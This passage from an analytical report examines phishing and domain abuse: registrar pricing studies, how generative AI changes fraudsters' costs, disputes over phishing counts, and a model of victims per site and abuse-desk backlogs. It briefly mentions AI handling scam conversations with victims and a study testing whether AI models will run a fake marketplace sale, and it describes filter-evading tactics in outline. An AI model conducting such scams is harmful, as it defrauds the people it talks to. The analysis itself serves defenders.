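The .top registry, ICANN's best example of successful enforcement, is a similar case on a larger scale. Of the .top names created in 2025, 1.79 million (more than a third) later appeared on blocklists. Faster suspensions may have protected many people, but they didn't stop fraudsters from buying .top names.

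A domain ending can grow quickly without this much abuse. In 2025, .XYZ gained 7.2 million new names, yet its blocklisted share was lower than .com's. Interisle couldn't establish how the .XYZ registry managed this.

### What attracts phishers to a seller

Cheap sellers may have other features that fraudsters like, so a list of the most abused ones can't show how much price matters. Nosyk and colleagues tried to separate these influences in the INFERMAL study. They started with 534,000 phishing addresses from three feeds between August 2023 and January 2024, then narrowed these to 28,000 domains that phishers had bought themselves. They had prices and other details for 31 of the registrars involved, which left 14,474 domains. Nearly half of these cost $2 or less. The average was $4.71, compared with $8.62 for legitimate domains, according to ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL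 Study* (2025).

The researchers recorded 73 features, including prices, payment methods, identity checks and suspension times, and condensed them to 14. They compared 1,066 combinations of a registrar and a domain ending, such as .top names at NameSilo, because the registrar sets some of the terms and the registry sets others. They used a statistical model to estimate how the number of phishing domains changes with one feature while the others stay the same.

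The model uses logarithms, so its coefficient of 0.40 for each dollar of discount means that each extra dollar multiplies the number of phishing domains by e^0.40, or about 1.49, a 49% increase. The table gives the main results, including one for APIs, which let a customer's software open accounts or buy domains automatically.

| Feature of the seller | Difference in phishing domains |
|---|---|
| API for opening accounts or buying domains | 401% more |
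| Free DNS service | 205% more |
| Free web hosting | 88% more |
| Each extra dollar of discount | 49% more |
| Accepts cryptocurrency | 30% more |
| Each dollar off the price | 6.6% more |
| Restrictions on who can register | 63% fewer |
| Checks that an email address or phone number works | 70% fewer |
| Accepts bank transfers | 74% fewer |
| Free security certificates | 81% fewer |

In INFERMAL's model, each dollar of discount is associated with 49% more malicious domains, while the figure for the price itself is 6.6%. A $2 name marked down from $5 is therefore associated with more phishing than a name that always costs $2. People often misquote the 49% as the effect of a lower price. Domain Name Wire's *What percentage of new domain registrations are for malicious purposes* (2026) reported that each dollar off registration fees leads to 49% more malicious domains, and Interisle and INFERMAL's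 own abstract describe the result in much the same way.

Even the correct figure shows only an association, as ICANN stressed in its clarifications. The certificate result, for example, is probably not causal, because a free certificate makes a fake bank page look more convincing and so seems unlikely to drive phishers away. Registrars that include certificates probably differ in some way the model doesn't measure.

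The same could be true of APIs. The model doesn't control for how many domains each seller handles, so if large registrars are more likely to offer an API, the 401% partly reflects their size. NameSilo sold 5,751 of the 14,474 phishing domains, so anything unusual about it could show up as an effect of the services it offers. The web hosting estimate rests on little data, since only 254 of the phishing domains came with a free hosting offer.

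Nosyk and colleagues also built a model comparing the phishing domains with about 15,400 legitimate ones. In this model, the effects of APIs, free hosting, payment methods and price were no longer statistically significant. Discounts and restrictions still had significant effects, but each dollar of discount raised the odds that a domain was malicious by only 1.3%, and restrictions lowered them by 19%. Discounts seem to attract all kinds of buyers, and phishers slightly more than others. The 49% figure gets far more attention, but this result is a better guide to whether a discount changes the mix of customers.

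Neither model can estimate how much phishing there would be if every seller changed its terms. Suppose phishers need 100 domains a week, and buy 80 from a registrar that charges $1 and 20 from one that charges $2. If the cheaper registrar raises its price to $2, they might buy 50 from each. A comparison of the two registrars would show that low prices had attracted abuse, but phishers would still be buying 100 domains a week.

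### Does quick suspension put phishers off?

INFERMAL found almost no relationship between how quickly registrars suspended domains and where phishers bought them. Slower registrars even had very slightly fewer phishing domains, the opposite of what we would expect if slow suspension attracted phishers. Nosyk and colleagues suggest that a site can earn enough in a short time that its owner doesn't care when it is suspended. That is plausible, since most victims arrive early.

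INFERMAL can't establish it, though, because the researchers kept only domains that a registrar or registry had suspended within a month of blocklisting. The domains in their uptime comparison lasted about an hour on average after being listed, and none lasted much longer than 18 hours, so the study compared fast registrars with slightly slower ones. A registrar that never suspended anything would have had no domains in the sample, however many phishers used it. Excluding long-lived domains also makes slow registrars look less popular than they are, which could hide phishers' preference for them or even make it appear reversed.

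The same filter weakens another result from the study. The researchers reported 768 of the domains to their registrars, and these lasted 70 minutes on average, compared with 61 minutes for those they didn't report. They suggest that registrars were already acting on the same phishing feeds. This may be true of quick registrars, but the result is little guide to those that leave domains up for months.

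The share of Trustname's domains reported for phishing rose sharply while ICANN was publicly pursuing the registrar, which suggests that phishers notice extreme differences in how quickly registrars act. Someone choosing a registrar may not care whether it acts in one hour or three, but could care if it takes three months.

### What happened when .cn became expensive

Studying price changes within a single domain ending avoids some of the problems of comparing different sellers. cctld.ru's *Chinese promotion backfires* reports that .club grew by 200,000 names in a month when the Chinese registrar Alibaba cut the price of a name to 3 yuan, about $0.44. According to Spamhaus, the share of .club domains used for spam rose from 17.9% during the promotion to 35.4% afterwards.

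The best-known domain price rise happened in China. In 2007 the .cn registry began selling names for one yuan, about 15 US cents. By the end of 2008, .cn had 13 million names, more than any other country-code domain, according to CENTR's *Evolution of .CN Registrations*. Spam and other abuse grew too, and the registry ended the offer in 2009. The minimum price rose to $10.

A higher price cleaned up .cn but did not stop the spammers. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) found that they switched to other domain endings. Many chose Russian domains, as *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules* (Prince, 2010) reported at the time.

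It's unclear how much of this was due to the price, because the registry also began to require a paper application with a copy of the buyer's identity document. Spamhaus doubted that the paperwork would do much, because buyers had a week to correct suspicious details and criminals had usually finished with a domain by then. If Spamhaus was right, the price probably had a larger effect than the paperwork, although a paper form would also slow down anyone trying to register many domains quickly.

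ICANN notes that .cn still requires identity checks but remains among the most abused domain endings, while Denmark's .dk also checks identities and has little abuse.

The tougher terms drove away many other customers. The number of .cn names fell from 13.7 million to just over 6 million within a year, according to the campaign group CADNA. Some of those names belonged to speculators, but spammers can hardly have owned all the names that were lost.

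Raising prices across all gTLDs would leave fraudsters with fewer cheap domains to switch to, but honest buyers would pay most of the increase. If fraudsters buy 10% to 20% of new domains and nobody changes how many they buy, other buyers would pay four to nine extra dollars for every extra dollar fraudsters pay. In practice, fraudsters would cut back more than most buyers because they buy so many names. They could also switch to country-code domains, free subdomains and hacked websites.

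Competition is pushing domain prices down. ICANN plans to introduce more gTLDs from 2027, and Interisle expects the new registries to compete on price, as many did after earlier expansions.

### Do registrars profit from fraud?

Interisle argues that some registrars and registries appear to make money selling domains to criminals. It reasons that sensible companies would have changed their prices by now if these sales consistently lost money. The payments also seem mostly genuine. Registrars can get a refund from the registry if they delete a name shortly after selling it, and they would presumably do this far more often if many buyers used stolen cards. Aaron adds that sellers are paid at registration and don't have to refund a customer whose domain they suspend.

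Interisle also offers a milder explanation, that a company may earn almost nothing from fraudulent customers but spend even less by ignoring them. Screening costs money and may drive away honest customers who would have bought more profitable services. In *The Internet's Continuous Crime Problem*, Tews (2026) emphasises the profits. Dawson writes on CircleID that how criminals pay is still an open question, which only the companies' own data can answer.

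None of them gives a figure for the revenue at stake, but at INFERMAL's average price of $4.71, the 8.5 million blocklisted domains would have brought in roughly $40 million, and the projected 16.8 million roughly $79 million. Both estimates are probably too high, since .BOND names sold for $0.75. By comparison, the 164.6 million existing .com names would bring Verisign about $1.7 billion a year at its wholesale price, before discounts. Fraudsters are therefore minor customers for the industry as a whole, but they appear to account for most of the new business at a registrar like NiceNIC.

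That makes mere tolerance the more likely explanation at large registrars with low abuse rates. Tolerance is a much less convincing explanation for a company whose new domains nearly all end up on blocklists, because such a company would have few honest customers to lose by screening.

Rebates can make a sale to a fraudster worth more to a registrar than the buyer pays. Suppose a registry pays a registrar $1 for every new name, but only if the registrar sells 100,000 in a quarter. With a week left, the registrar has sold 95,000. A customer who buys 5,000 random-looking names at cost brings no direct profit but triggers a $100,000 rebate. Registries and registrars usually keep such terms confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

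Handling abuse reports costs registrars money. If each case takes five minutes, as Ching assumes, and staff earn a hypothetical $20 an hour, one report costs about $1.67 in staff time, which is more than the full price of a .BOND name. A registrar that investigates every report properly may therefore lose money on a fraudster who buys cheap domains, while one that closes reports unread keeps whatever it made on the sale.

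## What generative AI changes in the cost and number of fraud sites

Besides a domain name, a fraudster has to pay for a web page, a server, a way to reach victims, sometimes staff to talk to them, and a way to turn stolen details into money. Generative AI makes some of these much cheaper and barely affects the cost of others.

### The fraudster's budget

The table gives budgets for two invented scams. One is the parcel scam, run from a rented phishing kit, and the other is a fake investment firm whose staff chat with victims for weeks before asking for a deposit. The kit and domain prices are close to real ones. The other figures are guesses, meant only to show where the money might go.

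| Item | Parcel scam, one week | Fake investment firm, one month | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page and translation | $130 | $500 | Almost free |
| Domains at $2 each | $40 | $20 | None |
| Hosting | $30 | $80 | None |
| Reaching victims | $800 | $4,000 | Better wording, same delivery cost |
| Talking to victims | $0 | $5,000 | Far fewer staff |
| Cashing out | $1,000 | $2,400 | Little |
| Total | $2,000 | $12,000 | |

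If AI makes the pages free and lets one person handle as many conversations as five used to, the parcel scam costs $130 (6.5%) less and the investment scam costs $4,500 (37.5%) less. Most of the investment scam's saving comes from staff.

Delivery stays expensive because fraudsters who advertise on social media have to pay the platform, whether a person or an AI wrote the advert. Many seem willing to pay. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) includes figures from the security firm ZeroFox, which found 571% more threats in Meta's advertising than in the previous quarter. ZeroFox gave growth rates without counts, so the starting number may have been small.

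Cashing out also depends on things a chatbot can't write, such as bank accounts. Fortra, another security firm that contributes to the APWG report, tracks a gang called Scripted Sparrow that sends companies fake invoices for executive coaching. The gang controls a large network of mule accounts, mostly at American banks. AI could draft the invoices in seconds, but the gang would still need accounts to receive the payments.

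The cost of one more site matters more to a registrar than the cost of a whole scam. Suppose a fraudster spends $1,000 a week on parcel sites. The kit costs $130, and each site needs a $2 domain and a few minutes of setup, which costs $1 in labour. The remaining $870 therefore pays for 290 sites. If AI replaces the kit and does all the setup, the fraudster pays only for domains, and $1,000 buys 500 sites.

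That is an increase of about 70%, and the price of domains prevents it from going higher. A registrar could produce almost the same increase without AI by cutting its price to the 75 cents that GMO charged for .BOND names. The fraudster would still pay for the kit and the labour, but could afford 497 sites. Free hosting platforms don't require fraudsters to buy domains, so the limit there is the number of accounts a fraudster can open.

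Fraudsters can buy domains in bulk without AI. *The hidden economy behind every scam email*, an article from the American think tank AEI, mentions an operation that registered 17,590 domains at one registrar in eight hours. An ordinary script can manage that rate of one every 1.6 seconds. At $2 each, the domains would have cost about $35,000, and a better language model would not have reduced that price.

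### What phishing kits had already made cheap

Copied pages were already nearly free before generative AI. Someone who rents the phishing kit Magic Cat for just over £100 a week and puts up 50 sites in that week pays about £2 a site, so AI can't save them much.

In the parcel scam, a kit has to copy a page and also pass on the victim's one-time code before the code expires. BetaNews' *Phishing-as-a-service kits doubled in 2025 as tactics evolve* reports that the security firm Barracuda found techniques for getting around such login checks in 48% of attacks. Barracuda also found that the number of known rented kits doubled during 2025. If AI were making kits unnecessary, we would expect the market for them to shrink. AI may be helping people write new kits, but the doubling alone doesn't show that.

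The objection that AI adds little is mostly right for a popular target like Royal Mail, but it is weaker for targets that no phishing kit covers. Suppose a developer charges $300 to copy a small credit union's website, and a fraudster expects to steal $200 from its members. The scam would lose money, so the fraudster doesn't try it. If AI can copy the site for $10, the same scam makes a profit of $190.

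Fraudsters appear to be going after smaller targets. APWG counted 941 impersonated brands in the second quarter of 2026, and half of them appeared in five attacks or fewer. Crane Authentication, a firm that tracks phishing for the same report, saw many organisations become targets for the first time, especially in telecoms. Fraudsters also imitated the Canadian electricity company Hydro-Québec and the government of British Columbia.

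New targets account for only part of the growth, though. According to Interisle's Cybercrime Information Center, the number of brands imitated in phishing rose 25%, from 2,694 in the year to April 2025 to 3,375 in the following year. Phishing attacks rose much faster, by 117%, so the average number of attacks per brand went from about 730 to 1,260.

Generative AI also helps with language. A scam aimed at one region needs text that sounds right there, and a fraudster no longer has to know anyone who speaks the language. In Fortra's sample of fraudulent emails, 9% were written in French and tried to get Canadian renters to send their rent through Interac, a Canadian payment service. These emails show that a narrow local scam can be worth running, but nothing in the APWG report links them to AI, and a French-speaking gang wouldn't need AI to write them.

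AI probably saves fraudsters the most on conversations with their targets, and this could also make fraud sites harder to find. Fortra noticed more phishers starting with what looks like an ordinary business inquiry and sending the link only to people who reply. Someone used to have to read and answer every reply, but AI can now do this cheaply. If a fraudster sends a link to 50 people who have already answered instead of to 50,000 strangers, far fewer people can report it, and a mail filter that scans the first message finds no link to check.

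### AI site builders

Tools such as Vercel's v0 and Lovable turn a written description into a working website. Strutt and Piscitello say v0 can produce pages almost identical to those of the brand a phisher is imitating, along with working login forms. A fraudster who uses v0 can also host the page with Vercel.

Copying a well-known login page with an AI site builder is convenient, but a phishing kit also produces a close copy, so victims have no obvious reason to fall for one more than the other. The builder's advantage is the time it saves when a fraudster imitates an organisation for the first time. To measure this, a researcher could ask people with no programming experience to copy a made-up bank's site, giving some a builder and others the tools that fraudsters had before, and compare how long they took. The researcher could then run detection tools on the same pages to see whether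 they miss more of the generated ones. Testing only whether a builder can copy a well-known login page would reveal little about the effect on fraud.

Strutt and Piscitello don't say how many phishing pages v0 has made, but their firm's counts put a rough ceiling on AI builders' share of the growth in attacks, if fraudsters leave the pages on the builders' own platforms. According to the Cybercrime Information Center, phishing attacks that used subdomain providers rose by 230,405 in the year to April 2026, while attacks of all kinds rose by 2,288,330. Even if AI builders had made all the additional pages on those providers, they would account for only about a tenth of the growth.

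The real share is probably much lower. In PhishEye's data, Vercel hosted 11% of the phishing on platforms. If the same was true of Interisle's 432,990 platform attacks, about 48,000 were on Vercel, or roughly 1% of all phishing. Some of those may not have involved v0, because people can publish pages on Vercel without it. Phishing on Vercel was also growing before the latest rise. Domain Name Wire's *Report names commonly used TLDs for phishing attacks* (2025) noted that Interisle's previous study had found increased abuse of vercel.app and of webflow.io, another website builder's domain.

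The ceiling has an important limitation, because a fraudster can generate a page with a builder, copy the code and publish it on their own domain. The page is then counted like any other phishing site, since nobody can tell from the hosting how it was made.

### How much phishing already uses AI

Security companies publish much larger figures for AI's role. KnowBe4, which sells anti-phishing training, says 86% of phishing attacks are "AI driven", according to Security MEA's *Knowbe4 Reports 86% of Phishing Attacks are Now AI-Driven*. The phrase could cover anything from asking a chatbot to correct a spelling mistake to having it build the site, choose the victims and answer their questions. Correcting spelling hardly changes how many sites a registrar has to deal with.

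TechNadu's *AI-Powered Phishing Accelerated to One Attack Every 19 Seconds in 2025* describes a report by the email security firm Cofense, which put the interval at 42 seconds a year earlier. Those rates equal about 1.7 million attacks a year, up from 750,000. As a sign of AI's influence, the article cites the 76% of attacks that used a unique web address for the first link.

Unique addresses are poor evidence of AI, because any program can add a random string to a link. Fraudsters may advertise a single site through thousands of customised links, so APWG counts the common base of the addresses. The finding that 82% of the malicious files were also unique is similarly weak evidence, because software could make small changes to files automatically long before generative AI.

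Netcraft's *AI-Powered Phishing, Quishing and Scalable Spoofing* (2025) lists AI tools, search engine manipulation, and rented phishing services as three things that are speeding up online crime. That seems more realistic than attributing nearly everything to AI, but the list doesn't show how much each contributes.

The high estimates of AI use may still be true, but that would make the totals more puzzling. APWG (2026) counted 3.76 million phishing attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, an increase of about 1%. Fraudsters could have switched to AI for most of their work and still produced about the same number of sites if something else limited them, such as the cost of reaching people or cashing out.

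### Whether phishing has increased

The two best-known counts seem to show opposite trends. APWG recorded 5% fewer attacks in the second quarter of 2026 (1,069,681) than in the second quarter of 2025 (1,130,393), while Interisle's yearly count more than doubled.

Interisle's longer record doesn't follow the spread of AI closely either. The table combines Interisle's latest figures with totals and growth rates from its earlier reports, which the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Landscape Studies* summarises.

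| Year to April | Phishing attacks | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 700,000 | |
| 2022 | 1.12 million | About 60% |
| 2023 | About 1.85 million | 65% |
| 2024 | 1.90 million | 3% |
| 2025 | 1.96 million | 3% |
| 2026 | 4.25 million | 117% |

Phishing grew by about 60% or more a year in the two years that fell mostly or entirely before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and hardly at all in the next two. AI may have taken time to reach fraudsters, and the tools of 2023 were much weaker than today's, but the quarterly figures don't show the gradual growth that gradual adoption should produce.

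| Interisle's quarter | Attacks | APWG's quarter | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | 661,783 | January to March 2025 | 0.9 to 1 million |
| May to July 2025 | 1,354,536 | April to June 2025 | 1,130,393 |
| August to October 2025 | 1,298,579 | July to September 2025 | 892,494 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1,206,064 | October to December 2025 | 853,244 |
| February to April 2026 | 1,028,332 | January to March 2026 | 971,181 |
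| May to July 2026 | 1,450,117 | April to June 2026 | 1,069,681 |

(The first APWG figure is an estimate, found by subtracting the other three quarters from the rounded total for 2025.)

The Cybercrime Information Center's count of phishing sites doubled from one quarter to the next in spring 2025, then fell for three quarters in a row. By May to July 2026 it was only 7% higher than a year earlier. APWG's figures for almost the same period fell by 5%. Both year-on-year comparisons show that the number of phishing sites barely changed between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

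The single jump also explains why Interisle's growth rates vary so much. Suppose a count is 1 a month until the end of April 2025 and 2 a month afterwards. The total for the year to April 2026 is then 24, up 100% from 12 the year before. If each year instead runs from September to August, four months of the earlier year come after the jump, so its total is 16. The next year's total is 24, an increase of 50%, even though the monthly count hasn't changed since the jump.

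Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain 2026*, published in October, reported 56% growth in phishing, according to the Cybercrime Information Center's *Cybercrime Supply Chain Studies*. If the 2026 edition covers September to August, as the 2023 edition did, most of that growth is probably the same jump measured again.

### What happened in spring 2025

Interisle may have started counting an additional source. Its 2025 report used four feeds: APWG, OpenPhish, PhishTank and Spamhaus. Its current description of its methods also includes phishing domains from SURBL. Interisle warned in the 2025 report that, according to research, adding sources always increases the number of phishing sites found.

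Interisle doesn't say when it added SURBL's data, but the timing of the jump is suspicious because it coincides with 1 May 2025, the first day of a new study year and a natural time to change sources. The data would have been easy to add, since the Cybercrime Information Center's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists SURBL among the feeds it collects for all kinds of online crime. Interisle doesn't seem to have recounted the earlier year with the extra source, because that year's total is still 1,963,390, the same as in the 2025 report.

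The sizes of the two counts support the same conclusion. In the year to April 2025, Interisle found about half as many attacks as APWG found in 2024, even though it used APWG's feed and three others. One reason is that it accepts only APWG reports with a high confidence rating. The following year, Interisle counted 4.25 million attacks, slightly more than the 3.85 million APWG counted from April 2025 to March 2026. This looks more like Interisle finding a larger share of existing phishing than like phishing doubling.

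Another comparison shows how much one feed can affect measured growth. URLAbuse's *topDNS presentation* compares two counts, made with similar methods, of domains that phishers bought for themselves. The count that includes Spamhaus roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, and its latest growth rate matches Interisle's. NetBeacon's count, which doesn't include Spamhaus, grew by about half. Some of the difference comes from timing, since NetBeacon's figures compare one July with the next, and they swung from a fall of 15% to a rise of 61%. Domain Name Wire reported that ICANN has also warned that abuse rankings can vary widely with the choice of blocklists.

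Some evidence suggests that adding SURBL as a source does not explain the whole increase. SURBL lists domains, so adding it should mainly have raised the count of attacks hosted on domains that fraudsters bought or hacked. But the Cybercrime Information Center's count of attacks at subdomain providers also more than doubled that quarter, from 48,126 to 105,785. One of the existing feeds may have started to report more attacks, or phishing itself may have surged. APWG's count also rose that spring, but by no more than about 25%.

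Much of the doubling therefore probably comes from a change in the sources or within one of them, and the rest from a smaller real increase. Interisle could settle the question by publishing totals for both years from the original four feeds.

### Why APWG's count may be too low

APWG's figures, by contrast, may miss real growth. APWG mainly counts sites advertised in phishing emails that its members and the public send in. Some mail systems now recognise these emails as harmful and stop people from forwarding them. This can reduce the number of sites APWG counts without taking any of them offline.

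Fraudsters also reach people by text message. Crane Authentication recorded 40% more phishing by text in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first. A fake courier site advertised only through iMessage may never appear in a reported email.

APWG's counts of email campaigns, which it distinguishes by subject line, show how unsteady the reporting can be. The count fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, while the number of phishing sites rose by 9%. In the next quarter the count recovered to 83,951. Phishers probably didn't halve and then double their email output so quickly while putting up slightly more sites throughout.

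The same caution applies to APWG's record month, April 2023, when it counted 597,789 attacks. Its count for June 2026 was 425,808, which is 29% lower, even though June was the highest month in more than three years. This difference is weak evidence that phishing has declined since the early days of generative AI, because one month can reflect a single large campaign. APWG and Interisle also disagreed about early 2023. Interisle saw a marked drop that February, after Freenom, a domain company popular with phishers, stopped registering names, but APWG's count peaked two months later.

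APWG's latest report wrongly describes the second-quarter total as the highest since the third quarter of 2025. That quarter had only 892,494 attacks, according to APWG's review of 2025, and the last higher total was in the second quarter of 2025.

### What neither count can show

More sites don't necessarily mean more messages or more victims. APWG's count of phishing sites rose by 31% between April and June 2026. Over the same months, the number of phishing emails that Microsoft detected fell from 2.7 billion to 2.4 billion, according to KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* (2026). APWG and Microsoft see different parts of the problem, so calculating emails per site from these figures would be risky. Still, the figures are consistent with fraudsters spreading fewer emails over more sites.

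APWG and Interisle count addresses and don't record whether each page was generated with AI or copied. To estimate AI's share, researchers would have to examine a random sample of the pages, and even then they might not be able to tell which ones were generated.

The counts are also least informative about the scams where AI probably saves the most. Fake investment firms and romance scams depend on long conversations, and blocklists have no separate category for them. Interisle counts a domain from SURBL or Spamhaus as phishing only if the list labels it as phishing. It also says that investment scams, fake shops and similar frauds accounted for most of the money lost to online crime in 2025. An AI-driven surge in those sites could leave both phishing counts unchanged.

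Interisle's wider count is more likely to capture investment scams because it includes domains used for spam and malware as well as phishing. According to the Cybercrime Information Center, the count rose from 8.6 million domains in the 2024 study to about 19.5 million in 2025 and nearly 24 million in 2026, so growth slowed from 126% to 21%. Spam accounted for much of the earlier jump, so this count can't isolate investment scams either.

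Registrars may have more to do. From May to July 2026, the Cybercrime Information Center found 914,576 domains that fraudsters had bought for phishing, 30% more than in the same months of 2025, while the number of phishing domains of all kinds rose by only 7%. Unless the center changed how it separates bought domains from hacked ones, fraudsters are relying less on hacked websites and buying more domains of their own, which registrars can safely suspend.

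## Estimating the effect of many more sites

Doubling the number of fraud sites would not necessarily double the number of victims, because that also depends on how long each site stays up, how many visits browsers block, and whether the extra sites reach new people. Nobody has measured all of this for the same sites at the same time, so an estimate has to combine figures from different years and fill the gaps with assumptions.

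### The harm formula

The estimate follows an average fraud site hour by hour from its first visitor. Each hour, a certain number of people would type in their details if the page loaded without a warning. Some of them escape because the site is already gone or their browser warns them. Adding up the rest over all the hours gives the number of victims per site, and multiplying by the number of sites gives the total.

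In symbols:

V = N × Σ a(t) × s(t) × (1 − b(t))

V is the total number of victims and N is the number of sites. For each hour t of a site's life, a(t) is the number of people who would fall for it, s(t) is the share of sites still online, and b(t) is the share of visits that warnings block. Σ means the sum over all the hours.

Suppose a site would defraud ten people in each of its first two hours, and nobody after that, if nothing stopped it. In the first hour, every site is online and there are no warnings. By the second hour, 60% of the sites are still online, and warnings block half the visits. The average site then has 10 + 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 13 victims, and 1,000 sites have 13,000 victims in total.

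Exposure time has to start with a site's first visitor. Lim and colleagues found a median of 16.3 days between registration and detection, but that period includes idle time, and counting it as exposure would greatly overstate the number of victims.

The formula also simplifies how removals and warnings interact. It multiplies s(t) by 1 − b(t), which is exact only if blocklists catch short-lived and long-lived sites equally often, but the pages that Google blocklists tend to stay online longer.

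### An illustration with the 2007 figures

Moore and Clayton estimated that a phishing site has 18 victims on its first day and 8 on each further day. With a mean lifetime of 61.7 hours, the average site has 18 + 8 × (61.7 − 24)/24 = 30.6 victims. They used the same reasoning to estimate losses of $160 million a year, based on about 9,347 ordinary phishing sites a year that imitated banks, 30 victims per site and a loss of $572 per victim.

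These figures are old and come from few sites, so they serve here only to show how the formula behaves.

| Change in removal | Victims per site | Growth in sites that it offsets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | None |
| Mean lifetime halved | 20.3 | 1.5-fold |
| Every site removed at 24 hours | 18 | 1.7-fold |

If the number of sites doubles while registrars and hosts halve the mean lifetime, the number of victims per original site still rises by a third, from 30.6 to 40.6. Halving the lifetime reduces each site's victims by less than half because most arrive on the first day.

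The exact figure depends on when in the first day the 18 people arrive. The 2007 web statistics don't show this because they were daily totals, but the lognormal curve of site lifetimes gives a range. If all 18 visit before anyone can remove the site, doubling the sites and halving every lifetime raises the total by 47%. If they arrive evenly over the 24 hours, the total rises by only 13%, because many sites are removed before the day ends.

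### What newer timing data changes

The study of a financial company's web logs from 2018 and 2019 has better data on timing. About 63 of every 100 victims had visited the phishing site by the time a phishing feed listed it. If every site were removed at that moment, those 63 would still be victims, so the number of sites could rise about 1.6-fold before the total number of victims exceeded its original level. If takedowns only halved the number of people caught after the listing, about 81 victims would remain, and doubling the number of sites would still produce 63% more victims than before.

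Defenders would have to cut the victims of each site from 100 to 50 to keep the total steady if the number of sites doubled. If people arrive evenly over the nearly nine hours between the first visit and the listing, defenders would have to find each site about an hour and three-quarters earlier than they do now and remove it at once. If the number of sites rose tenfold, they would have to remove each one within about an hour and a half of its first victim.

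To estimate how much browser warnings help, the same study also tracked the share of victims whose browsers had built-in protection. An hour after a site was added to a blocklist, that share had fallen to 72% of its earlier level. It fell to 44% after two hours and stayed below 10% from the seventh hour. Warnings therefore protect late visitors to a listed site fairly well, even if the site stays up, but they don't help visitors to the many sites that no blocklist ever includes.

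Data on the Magic Cat phishing kit provide a rough check on how many people each site catches today. *Phishing network around "Darcula" exposed for scam text messages* (heise online) reports that the kit's users, a network known as Darcula, collected 884,000 cards from 13 million clicks in seven months. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported that the operation used 20,000 domains, which works out to 650 clicks and 44 cards per domain. The 44 cards are somewhat more than the 30.6 victims per site in 2007, but the similarity may be partly luck because the domain count may cover a different period from the card count.

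### When reports start to queue

So far the lifetime of a site has not depended on how many other sites there are. It will if abuse desks fall behind.

*Namecheap phishing report data for 2025* (Smigelski, 2026) gives a total of 432,796 phishing reports for Namecheap and Spaceship, or about 1,186 a day. The companies haven't said how many they could handle. If we assume they can decide 1,500 a day, reports could grow by 26% before a lasting queue formed.

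If reports doubled to 2,371 a day, the desk would fall behind by about 870 a day. After 30 days, about 26,000 reports would be waiting, which is about 17 days' work. If r reports arrive each day and the desk can decide c a day, a report that arrives after T days of overload waits (r/c − 1) × T days. If reports rose tenfold instead of doubling, the wait after 30 days would be 207 days.

A desk running at 79% of its capacity is already vulnerable to bursts, even though there is little sign of trouble in its queue. If 4,500 reports arrived in a single day, 3,000 would be left undecided. The desk normally has room for only 314 extra reports a day, so it would need almost ten days to catch up.

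A desk whose capacity grows as fast as its reports never builds up this backlog. At five minutes a report, the 2025 volume takes roughly twenty full-time employees, so a doubling would require twenty more and a tenfold rise would require 180 more. A company with 27 million domains could probably afford twenty more employees, but it would be much more reluctant to pay for 180 and would more likely change how it handles reports.

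The order in which the desk handles reports also matters. If it takes the oldest first, after a month of doubled volume it is working on sites reported 17 days earlier, when most of their victims have already been defrauded. If it takes the newest first, it handles 63% of reports as quickly as before and never reaches the other 37%. Taking the newest first protects more people, although someone whose report is never handled would reasonably call it neglect.

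Sorting the reports would help even more. Namecheap and Spaceship confirmed phishing in 27% of them, or about 320 a day. If that number doubled to 640, it would still be well within the assumed capacity, so a quick first check to pick out the likely cases could let the desk keep up with them even as the total queue grew. A tenfold increase, to 3,200 a day, would exceed that capacity however well the desk sorted the reports.

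Reports may also grow more slowly than sites. In the year to April 2026, the Cybercrime Information Center collected 87% more phishing reports but counted 117% more attacks, so the average number of reports per attack fell from 2.0 to 1.7. This is weak evidence because the Center's sources probably changed. One ticket can also cover several domains, as Smigelski noted, and a desk that suspends forty domains from one good report has far less to do than one that receives forty reports.

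### Deciding to launch another site

Fraudsters choose how many sites to set up, partly in response to the defences. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) sets out a simple version of this decision for targeted emails. The expected takings are the money a target could lose, times the chance that the target clicks, times the chance that a click turns into money. The cost is the phisher's time, valued at a wage, plus fixed expenses such as computing. The phisher goes ahead if the expected takings at least cover the cost.

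The same test works for a site. Suppose each victim's details bring in $1 on average, after allowing for cards that banks block, and that a site and the messages advertising it cost $25. With 30.6 victims, the fraudster makes $5.60. If faster takedown would cut that to 20.3 victims, the site would lose $4.70, so the fraudster doesn't launch it. Faster takedown then prevents all 30.6 thefts, compared with about ten under the harm formula with a fixed N.

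If AI and a cheaper domain reduce the cost to $15, the site earns a $5.30 profit even with the faster takedown, so the fraudster launches it after all. But if each victim is worth $50, a site with 20 victims brings in about $1,000, and neither the faster takedown nor the lower cost changes the decision. Takedown deters fraudsters only when they are close to breaking even. Large profit margins would explain why Nosyk and colleagues found that suspension times barely affected where phishers bought domains, although their sample left out the slowest suspensions.

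For scams that rely on conversation, the scammer's cost depends more on the number of people contacted than on the number of sites. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which tests whether AI models will run a fake marketplace sale, notes that an AI scammer still pays for computing in every conversation. Most people who reply never send money, so the money from those who do has to cover the cost of talking to everyone else.

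Fraudsters also launch sites to replace lost ones. Keeping one site working at all times requires twice as many sites if each lasts half as long, so faster takedown can double N even without AI.

Replacing lost sites isn't the only reason fraudsters register new domains. Moore and Clayton found that the rock-phish gang tended to add hijacked machines on the days when it lost them, with a correlation of 0.74. For domains the correlation was only 0.34, and the gang kept buying names while the old ones still worked. Moore and Clayton suggest that spam filters had blocked the old names. If so, some of the growth in fraud domains is a sign that filters work, and the additional domains may only win back visitors the fraudster had lost.

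### When sites compete for the same people

The formula uses the same number of victims for every new site. As sites multiply, the number of victims per site must eventually fall, because only a limited number of people are waiting for a parcel, have money in an account and will believe a text message.

*A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishers to fishermen on an open sea. Phishers share a limited pool of stealable money. The pool refills slowly, and each theft can remove more than the stolen amount, because the victim becomes more careful with the rest. As phishers put in more effort, their total takings rise to a peak and then fall, because they empty the pool faster than it refills.

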